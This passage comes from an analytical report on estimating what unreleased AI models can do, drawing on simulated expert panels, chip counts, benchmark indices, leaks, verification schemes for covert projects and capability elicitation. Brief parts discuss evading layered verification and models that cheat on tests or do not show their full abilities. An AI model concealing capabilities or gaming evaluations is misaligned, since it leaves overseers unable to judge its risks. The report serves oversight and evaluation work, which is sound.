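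Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. For hidden capabilities, their method covers only the last part of the inference, because someone first has to estimate what the model would score. It can accept an uncertain score, though. Suppose experts think an attack would succeed 30 percent of the time if the attackers' AI could solve only easy tasks, 50 percent if it could solve medium ones and 70 percent if it could solve hard ones. An analyst gives Northlake's fictional model, Heron, a 20 percent chance of reaching only the easy tasks, 50 percent the medium ones and 30 percent the hard ones. The attackers' chance of success with Heron is then:

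0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 52 percent

### Language models on the panel

Nine experts took weeks to fill in one of SaferAI's nine models. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters with different security backgrounds. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Claude also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that such an AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

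Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this kind of panel more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI report, so the two projects are not fully independent.) They used three security benchmarks as ground truth: BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, where AI systems must demonstrate known flaws in open-source software. For each system, they hid its score, showed five simulated experts the other systems' scores and descriptions, and averaged the experts' estimates of the hidden score.

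For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 respectively, the correlations between estimated and true scores were 0.97 and 0.95 on BountyBench, 0.97 and 0.98 on Cybench, and 0.91 and 0.93 on CyberGym. The average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from always guessing the other systems' average score. Memory does not explain the result, because the two models' training data ended before BountyBench and CyberGym came out, and when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench scores with no other information, the errors were about three to four times as large.

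The BountyBench correlation is high partly because AI systems were much better at repairing flaws than at detecting them. Predicting only the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

The panels depended on the systems' names, which is a more serious problem for anyone judging a hidden model. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions, the correlations fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. (Guessing near the average of the visible scores produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest.) With the names restored, one simulated expert guessed about 30 percent for GPT-4o, reasoning that it was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (60 percent) but clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5 percent). Heron has a name but no public reputation, so a panel could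 compare it only with Northlake's earlier models.

The largest error on CyberGym came where the hidden system was better than every system the panel could see, as an unreleased model that leads the field would be. The simulated experts were also overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts in two security studies. In the first, an earlier project led by Malcolm Murray, two human panels estimated an attacker's chance of creating working malware with AI help, given a 25 percent chance without it. The human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8, so both were closer to it than the second human panel was. This is a modest result because the human panels were so far apart.

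The second was SaferAI's ransomware study. The models again matched people fairly well on probabilities but not on quantities. These are the median answers for an AI that can solve the hardest task, with the total calculated by multiplying the first two columns:

| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker each year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
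| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1 predicted about 13 times as many attacks as the human experts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, had given lower quantities than the experts. If a government used one model for its panel, the answer would depend heavily on which model it chose.

### When the panellists share their mistakes

One question in the ransomware study shows how a panel of models can agree on a misreading. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. SaferAI meant the average payment among victims who pay, and the human experts took it that way. But four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Opus 4.1 panellists included the victims who pay nothing:

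0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

The wording allowed this reading. Still, eight of ten panellists, running on models from two companies, started from nearly the same figure, and a reader could easily have taken that agreement for strong confirmation.

Feedback made the Opus panel's estimates worse. The one panellist that read the question as intended first answered $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after a summary showed that its answer was unusually high. The panel's written explanations never mentioned the multiplication, which appeared only in the models' reasoning traces, the working they produce before answering. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panellists gave first estimates within 6 percent of $550,000.

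Giving a model different characters adds little independence. In the first round of the ransomware study, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task on average, while the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback these figures were 0.5 and 4.4. Suppose the errors of five characters have a correlation of 0.9 (nobody has measured the real figure). By the formula for correlated readings, the variance of their average is:

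σ²(0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 5) = 0.92σ²

This is only 8 percent less than the variance of a single reading, so the five characters are worth about 1.1 independent readers.

Using different models is better, but they are also trained on much of the same public text and can pick up the same errors. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of ice sheets and sea levels with two language models, both models' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. The models may have shared an error, or the humans may have been wrong. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6, so overlapping training data does not always produce agreement.

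When the question is about AI, shared training data probably also make the panel's models out of date in the same way. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, and any model asked about a newer rival has information mainly about older systems unless the briefing describes the latest ones. An organiser can reduce these risks by using several companies' models and keeping their first answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by how much the first answers vary and how much the underlying models disagree, because the final answers vary too little.

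### An index of the distance to superintelligence

Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, argues that the heads of AI companies have too much money at stake to be reliable on how close superintelligence is. He runs Q16, a public benefit corporation that has created an index to replace their claims. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the distance to the threshold of superintelligence already covered. Experts separately assess five areas, including reasoning, autonomy and AI's ability to improve itself, and reasoning counts most. Q16 waits for at least ten qualified people to respond, then publishes the median and the spread but no individual scores.

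Keeping the experts apart makes their estimates more independent, and publishing the spread is better than publishing only the average. But Caruso admits that the endpoint is not precisely defined. One expert may imagine a system that outperforms any person at desk work, and another a system that outperforms all of humanity, so they could give very different scores to the same progress. Even with a shared endpoint, "0.6 of the distance" assumes equal steps, which capability scales lack, and no future event could show that 0.6 was wrong. A probability for a defined threshold would avoid both problems.

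Q16 PBC excludes employees of the companies it assesses. This removes an obvious reason to exaggerate but also excludes nearly everyone who has used an unreleased model, so the index mostly reflects public evidence. The recruitment notice seeks volunteers interested in what may happen "once superintelligence arrives", which may attract people who already expect it soon. Caruso calls the selection of experts the problem he most wants critics to examine, and describes the early pool as small and its readings as preliminary.

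He also discloses that Q16 sells a paid version with more analysis. He argues that this rewards accuracy rather than any particular date, but customers cannot check the accuracy of an index with no defined endpoint. They may be more willing to pay for a number that keeps changing. Q16 scheduled its first full quarterly cycle for 1 to 31 October 2026, and web searches have not found a result.

### Which way panels lean

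The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, has compared forecasts with outcomes for a tournament it held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. Its results, in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, cover 38 questions, including four on AI performance. These are the probabilities that participants gave to the outcomes that occurred by mid-2025:

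| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single row would be weak evidence of bias. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would occur. But the outcomes had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they were bound to occur together or not at all, that chance could be as high as 8.6 percent. The four misses are therefore evidence of bias, but weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

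The participants were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. An organiser therefore can't correct an AI panel's estimates by measuring its members' general optimism.

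Favouring the people with the best forecasting records would not have helped either. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the superforecasters did worse on the questions about AI. This is a reason to use seed questions about AI when weighting panellists.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but it did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit such formulas, so this result may not hold for questions about AI alone. Even so, a panel estimating hidden capabilities should at least see the trend before it answers and explain any departure from it.

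Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters how AI would affect the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most of the experts did not expect models to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but models crossed it in early 2025.

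Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Planned Obsolescence reviewed its December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025 and found that they had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The benchmark result comes from one person answering five questions, but it shows that people who correct for past surprises can overshoot.

The institute now runs a larger panel, LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people, neither of which can be seen in a published median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research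 and Development*, the median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of the problems in a hard programming benchmark by 2030. Since earlier medians were too low, organisers should publish the upper quarter of answers as well.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, argues that LEAP respondents probably misread a long, complicated question that mixed their beliefs about AI progress with their beliefs about the panel's own accuracy. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the main findings stood.

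Panels that judge hidden models may have a smaller bias than these forecasts suggest, because the time gap is usually shorter. The tournament's participants forecast about three years ahead. A panel that believes AI is progressing half as fast as it really is would miss a year and a half of progress over three years, but only one month when judging an unreleased model two months ahead of the public ones. The panel would do much worse on a secret project that was years ahead, and it might not be able to tell which case it faced.

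## Estimates from compute, hiring, releases and leaks

Some public evidence supports careful numerical estimates, but usually of something other than a hidden model's capabilities, such as how many chips a company has. Inferring from those estimates what the company's best model can do is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Counting chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the computing power (compute) available to five leading developers. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed in 8-bit operations per second.

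OpenAI is one of the easier cases, because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures into chips in four steps:

1. Adjust the disclosed power for rounding and other errors. Epoch allows a 10 percent chance that the figures include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the chips.
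2. Divide each year's added power among chip types in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, allowing half to two quarters for installation.
3. Divide each type's power by what one chip and its share of the surrounding equipment need.
4. Convert the chips to H100e and add them up.

A computer repeats the calculation with values drawn from a range for each uncertain input. The median result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

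Steps 2 to 4 follow rules, and anyone can rerun them from Epoch's published code. The 10 percent in step 1 is a judgement. Epoch justifies it by saying that technology companies usually quote power without overheads and that the other reading would give a surprisingly low total. The second reason is weaker because it lets the analyst's expectations influence an estimate that is supposed to test them.

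As a cross-check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices. This method gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, very close to the first estimate. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000, though their intervals overlapped. The methods depend on different assumptions, so their agreement is useful evidence. However, a company that wanted to look bigger could exaggerate both its power and its spending.

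Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity. Epoch relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a rival look small, so Epoch uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then allows for the Amazon chips in Anthropic's fleet, which do less work per watt:

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

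Anthropic's spending implies a lower figure. It reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, and 42 percent of OpenAI's chips would be about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch's interval. But Amazon's Indiana campus, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably uses held another 200,000. A total of 730,000 would leave almost nothing for the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents, so the two sites support the memo. As possible explanations for the relatively low spending, Epoch suggests that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and that its chips are cheaper to rent.

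For Google DeepMind, Epoch starts with the 3.42 million H100e that it thinks Google had in operation, then estimates how much of this DeepMind used. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch assigns DeepMind 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

This gives about 1.6 million H100e. Google's statement supports the 50 percent, but Epoch says the other two percentages require "significant guesswork". SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research alone at about 40 percent of Google's total. That is hard to reconcile with half of Google's computing serving the cloud business, because only 10 percent would be left for DeepMind's consumer products and all of Google's advertising systems. Epoch also has to estimate how much of Meta's computing goes to its frontier lab, since Meta uses many of its chips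 to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch calls that estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100e (90% interval) | Main evidence | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Its own power figures | What the figures include |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's chip purchases | DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A rival's leaked memo | Whether the memo is right |
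| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chip purchases | The lab's share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Company filings and satellite images | What was running by December |

These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

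### From chips to capability

A developer's chip count limits how big a training run can be. If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100e for a single 90-day run at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run could have performed about 10²⁸ operations. But developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. The largest run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100 chips, less than 5 percent of the computing power it owned at the end of 2024. An analyst who assumed that Meta had used everything it owned would have overestimated the run's size more than 20-fold.

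Even the size of the training run isn't enough to tell how good a model is, because developers differ in their data and methods. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that the developers with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models. In May 2026 it judged that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model uses software tools to do programming work, although DeepMind probably had more chips than Anthropic.

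A sensible rule would let compute lower a rating but never raise it. Northlake's 40,000 chips did not affect the rating of its fictional model, Heron, because many companies with that many chips have mediocre models. If Northlake had only 500 chips, an analyst would have reason to doubt that it had trained a leading model, though it could have rented computing power she didn't know about or adapted someone else's model.

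### Putting public models on one scale

A developer's public models are better evidence, since its hidden model is usually their successor. To project from one to the other, an analyst needs a scale that covers many generations of models, which no single benchmark does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

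predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster as capability increases. A computer fits all the values together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, as long as the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlapped enough.

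The scores cannot determine where the scale starts or how big its units are. For example, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 150. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results.

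An analyst can also run the formula backwards to place a hidden model from a leaked score, s:

C = D + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, and a leaker says that Heron scored 95 percent. That score implies a capability of 2.98, while a true score of 98 percent would imply 3.30. The difference equals about seven months of progress at 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for leading models. The same three-point error between 50 and 53 percent would equal less than a month. A near-perfect score therefore shows that a model's capability is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but gives only a rough idea of how far above.

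The calculation also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, though the index predicts most benchmarks fairly well. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A hidden model trained mainly for hacking could be much more dangerous than its general score suggests.

### Scores that developers choose

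Developers can make a model look better by publishing only its best results. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks, expressed in index points, scatter around its true level with a standard deviation of 3. If its developer publishes only the best four, which is enough for a place on the index, their average will be about 2.7 points too high, even if every score is reported honestly.

Epoch AI reduces the bias from selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad. It also warns that developers may train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Outsiders can't run their own tests on an unreleased model, so a rule for rating one should require raters to check which results the developer normally publishes and to treat a missing result as a possible bad one.

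The Chinese company Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results when it announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The independent commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. The list had no cybersecurity or biology tests and no serious mathematics. K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, when Epoch tested it on difficult mathematics. scaling01 calculated a provisional index score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which was released in 2025.

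### How many months behind?

People often express the gap between models in months, which they can count in several ways. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's present capability, and a forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. Progress comes in separate releases, so an analyst can measure the lag either from the models just above and below the follower or as the distance between smooth trend lines.

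scaling01 used all of these methods in July 2026, with two indices:

| Measure | Index | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| K3 against the nearest earlier American models | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |
| Chinese against American trend | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 |
| K3 against the nearest earlier American models | Epoch | 4.4–5.3 |
| Chinese against American trend | Epoch | 6.1 |
| Time for the Chinese trend to reach Claude Mythos Preview | Epoch | 11 |

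K3 is good at agentic tasks and short programming problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. For its own index, Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results and gives more credit for hard ones. The forward-looking estimate also depends on the Chinese trend continuing, and its 90 percent band runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

A newer estimate covers only cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Like the first four figures in the table, this is a backward-looking lag between public models. A government that wants to know how long its lead will last needs the forward-looking lag.

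### Adding a lead for the internal model

Having placed a developer's latest public model on the index, an analyst can estimate its hidden one:

hidden model's score = public model's score + months of lead × points gained per month

The public score comes from a rule, but the other two inputs are less reliable. Including Mythos Preview raised scaling01's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models had improved by more than a third, from 18.1 to 25 points a year. Mythos Preview's score of 161 was inferred, because Anthropic had published only a result on its own version of the index.

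Suppose Northlake's public model scores 155. With a two-month lead, Heron would score about 158 at the slower rate and 159 at the faster one. With a six-month lead, it would score 164 or 167.5. The lead affects the estimate more than the rate does here, and it is usually the input with the least evidence.

Past releases can show how long developers have a model internally before launching it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. An analyst could collect these delays for each developer and use their median as a default estimate. But this rule would fail if a company started keeping its best models for itself, because the analyst could measure the delay only for models that the company eventually released.

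A long period without a release is also ambiguous, because the company might be holding back a strong model or might have trained a disappointing one. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, the model from its largest disclosed training run, and never released it. A formula that adds points for every month without a release would give higher scores to failed projects.

### Job postings and late nights

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the positions open at leading developers in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

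These figures are shares of vacancies, not of staff, so they don't show that the two companies had lost interest in research. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its total, so it had about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research. With a hypothetical 300 openings a year earlier, 45 of them in research, its research share would have halved while the number of research openings rose. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

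Job postings are more informative about products and plans. OpenAI had 15 openings related to a consumer device, including one for a camera engineer and one for someone to run AI models on the device itself. Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds realistic settings for training AI agents on long tasks. This is evidence that Anthropic wanted its models to do long tasks, but Anthropic would have needed the same people whether the work was going well or badly.

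An analyst can count job postings by a fixed rule. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, so she can choose her search terms in advance and track the counts every month. The counts are harder to interpret, because if Northlake stops hiring software engineers, Heron may be doing their work, or Northlake may have run out of money. Northlake also writes its own postings and could publish misleading ones at almost no cost.

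Activity around an AI company's offices, such as lights on at midnight or a full car park on Sunday, is weaker evidence still, because staff also work late before a product launch, during a service failure or when investors are visiting. Amateur observers have long drawn the same kind of inference about the Pentagon, claiming that a rush of pizza orders nearby precedes military action. Suppose late nights occur in 30 percent of weeks with a breakthrough and 20 percent of weeks without one. Seeing them should raise the estimated probability of a breakthrough that week from 20 percent to only 27 percent.

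An observer who tracks 20 unrelated signs, each of which looks unusual in one week out of 20, will see at least one unusual sign in 64 percent of weeks. Observers should therefore choose their signs in advance and record quiet weeks as well as busy ones, because otherwise they'll remember the full car park that preceded a launch and forget the full car parks that no launch followed.

### What leaks add

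Leaks are often the only evidence directly about a hidden model's performance. Unlike satellite images or job postings, they can come from people who have used the model. But outsiders can rarely check them, and the leaker chose what to reveal.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that 13 percent of the whistleblowers studied were anonymous and 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. The risk of retaliation makes a named insider's claim more credible, since she has something to lose. It also deters other people from speaking, so an absence of leaks is poor evidence that a company has nothing to hide.

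A leaker who takes that risk may still be wrong. An engineer could have watched Heron do a week's work without knowing that a colleague had restarted it twice. Rules like those for Heron can limit how far such a claim moves the rating, but the analyst still has to judge whether the leaker was in a position to know.

Leaks can also enter an estimate unnoticed. Epoch's figure for Anthropic's chips draws on the OpenAI memo, so an analyst who treated that figure and a newspaper story about the memo as independent evidence of Anthropic's strength would be counting the memo twice.

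### Looking for a secret project

When a government hides a whole project, analysts have no public models or job postings to start from, but they can try to count the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is about the bottom of the interval. Any higher figure depends on how much smuggling the investigators missed.

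Trade records account for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the price the universities paid, the purchases and shipments together come to about 500 chips, well under 1 percent of Epoch's median. Such records are good evidence that smuggling happens but can't show its scale. A smuggled chip also doesn't prove that a secret AI project exists, since an ordinary company may have bought it to serve customers.

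Countries that agreed to limits on AI could look for violations more systematically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, proposes six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into AI chips would record what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network would copy the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
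4. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors would interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted messages and hacking.

Satellite images and public information would supplement these layers, but the paper describes both sources as less robust. Much of the technology for the first three layers still needs to be developed. The last three could start sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

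With several layers of detection, a cheat must evade all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. The paper calls its layers "largely independent", but whistleblowing, interviews and human spying all depend on insiders being willing to talk. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all six missing a violation would be 6.3 percent. Sensors and network devices also can't monitor undeclared chips, so a search for a hidden data centre would depend heavily on insiders, intelligence and the tracking of chips from the factory onward.

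The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how big a covert project could be. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect.

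Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, reports the project's view that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and searches for large data centres. The other 1.5 percent is a pessimistic allowance. The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its policies competently.

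These percentages depend on inspections and controls that don't exist yet. They would be far too optimistic for an analyst today, when Epoch cannot say which buildings house most leading AI chips.

Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because progress depends heavily on computing power. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. That is still more than twice what Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2024. The main uncertainty is how many new methods the covert team could copy or discover, since better methods let it do more with the same chips. Under Plan A, legal developers would try to limit this by improving their models mainly with more computing power, which is harder to copy than an idea.

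An analyst can also learn from a search that finds nothing. Suppose she initially gives a 20 percent chance that a covert project exists, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of detecting one each year. (Both figures are invented.) After t years without a detection:

chance of a project = (0.2 × 0.7^t) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7^t + 0.8)

The estimated chance that a project exists falls to 15 percent after one year without detection, 8 percent after three and 4 percent after five. But the formula uses the same chance of detection every year, and projects that survive several years are probably better hidden. Suppose half of all possible projects were poorly hidden, with a 50 percent chance of detection each year, and half were well hidden, with a 10 percent chance. The average chance of detection in the first year would still be 30 percent, but after five years without detection the chance that a project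 exists would be 7 percent, not 4. A rule that lowers the estimate by the same factor every year would therefore create too much confidence that there is no project.

### Comparing the traces

The traces compare roughly as follows for an analyst estimating what one unreleased model can do. The rankings are judgements, and how independent a trace is depends on where the evidence came from in each case.

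| Trace | Strength as evidence of capability | Independence | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' tests of the developer's public models | Strong for a starting level, weak for the size of the lead | High | Hard to inflate, easier to understate |
| Scores the developer publishes for the unreleased model | Moderate | Low, since the developer chooses them | Easy to select, risky to invent |
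| Named insider's account | Moderate if she used the model | High, unless colleagues share her source | Possible, but costly if exposed |
| Anonymous leak | Weak alone | Often low, since many stories may have one source | Easy |
| Power, spending and chip purchases | Weak, though they limit the size of training runs | Moderate, since estimates share inputs | Hard for large sites, easier for company statements |
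| Trade and procurement records | Very weak, since they show only that chips moved | High | Hard to fake, easy to avoid |
| Job postings | Weak, since they show plans | Low, since the developer writes them | Easy |
| Activity around offices | Very weak | Low, since a launch affects many signs at once | Easy |

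## Direct testing when a model may not show all it can do

Running a model on tasks gives stronger evidence than purchases, job postings or most leaks, but a tester can still miss abilities the model has or overrate a model that cheats.

### Why a test usually gives a lower bound

Suppose Northlake lets an outside tester try its fictional model, Heron, on a week-long software job. A success would show that Heron can do the job, but a failure could be bad luck. Even if Heron failed 20 times out of 20, its success rate could still be nearly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 attempts about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, someone free to keep trying would need only about seven attempts on average to succeed.

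Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far tests fall short. They place tests along a scale of danger, and the estimate is the highest level at which a test detects something. Tests above the AI system's true level, y, always fail. Below y, every short stretch of the scale has some chance of producing a detection, and the test intensity, k, is the rate of detection per level. If k is the same everywhere, the chance that the estimate falls more than s levels short is:

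e^(−ks)

Adding up this chance over every s from 0 to y gives the average shortfall:

expected shortfall = (1 − e^(−ky)) ÷ k

With k at 0.5 and y at 10, the shortfall is 1.99 levels, so testers would on average rate a level 10 system at about 8. The shortfall cannot exceed 1/k, which is 2 here, however capable the system is. Doubling the test intensity would halve that limit.

Results get much worse when hard tests are scarce. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, testers want to know whether a system has passed level 5, but they do little testing above level 6. Their chance of missing a level 10 system altogether rises from just under 10 percent to 40 percent. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6, the expected shortfall for that system grows from 2 levels to 4.6. Quadrupling the testing below level 6 would reduce the shortfall only to 3.6 levels. Competition between developers makes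 this shortage of hard tests likely, because it leaves little time to build them before each release.

An analyst can't use the formula to correct a real test result, though. The formula assumes that danger lies on a single scale with equal steps and that tests never give false alarms. Bova and colleagues say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out k from testers' published evaluations. Adding two levels to every rating would be arbitrary, because the size of the error is unknown.

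A success also sets a lower bound only for tasks like those in the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways in which METR's software tasks differ from ordinary work, most of which METR had pointed out itself: a computer can score every answer, no other agents are involved, and mistakes carry a penalty in few tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. A benchmark result doesn't automatically carry over to a messy job, as he says, but his data don't set an upper limit on capability because they show how models did in everyday use, which may fall short of what they could do with a better setup.

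### Bringing out a model's full performance

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to reduce the shortfall through model elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the main techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and choose the best. They may also put it in a scaffold that guides it through repeated steps, or have several copies criticise one another's work.

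AISI's testers follow a checklist so that others can repeat and compare their experiments. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and check for leaks between the material used to tune the setup and the material used to score it. They look for obvious breakdowns, such as a model misusing a tool, and fix them before drawing conclusions. They also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't have to try them again.

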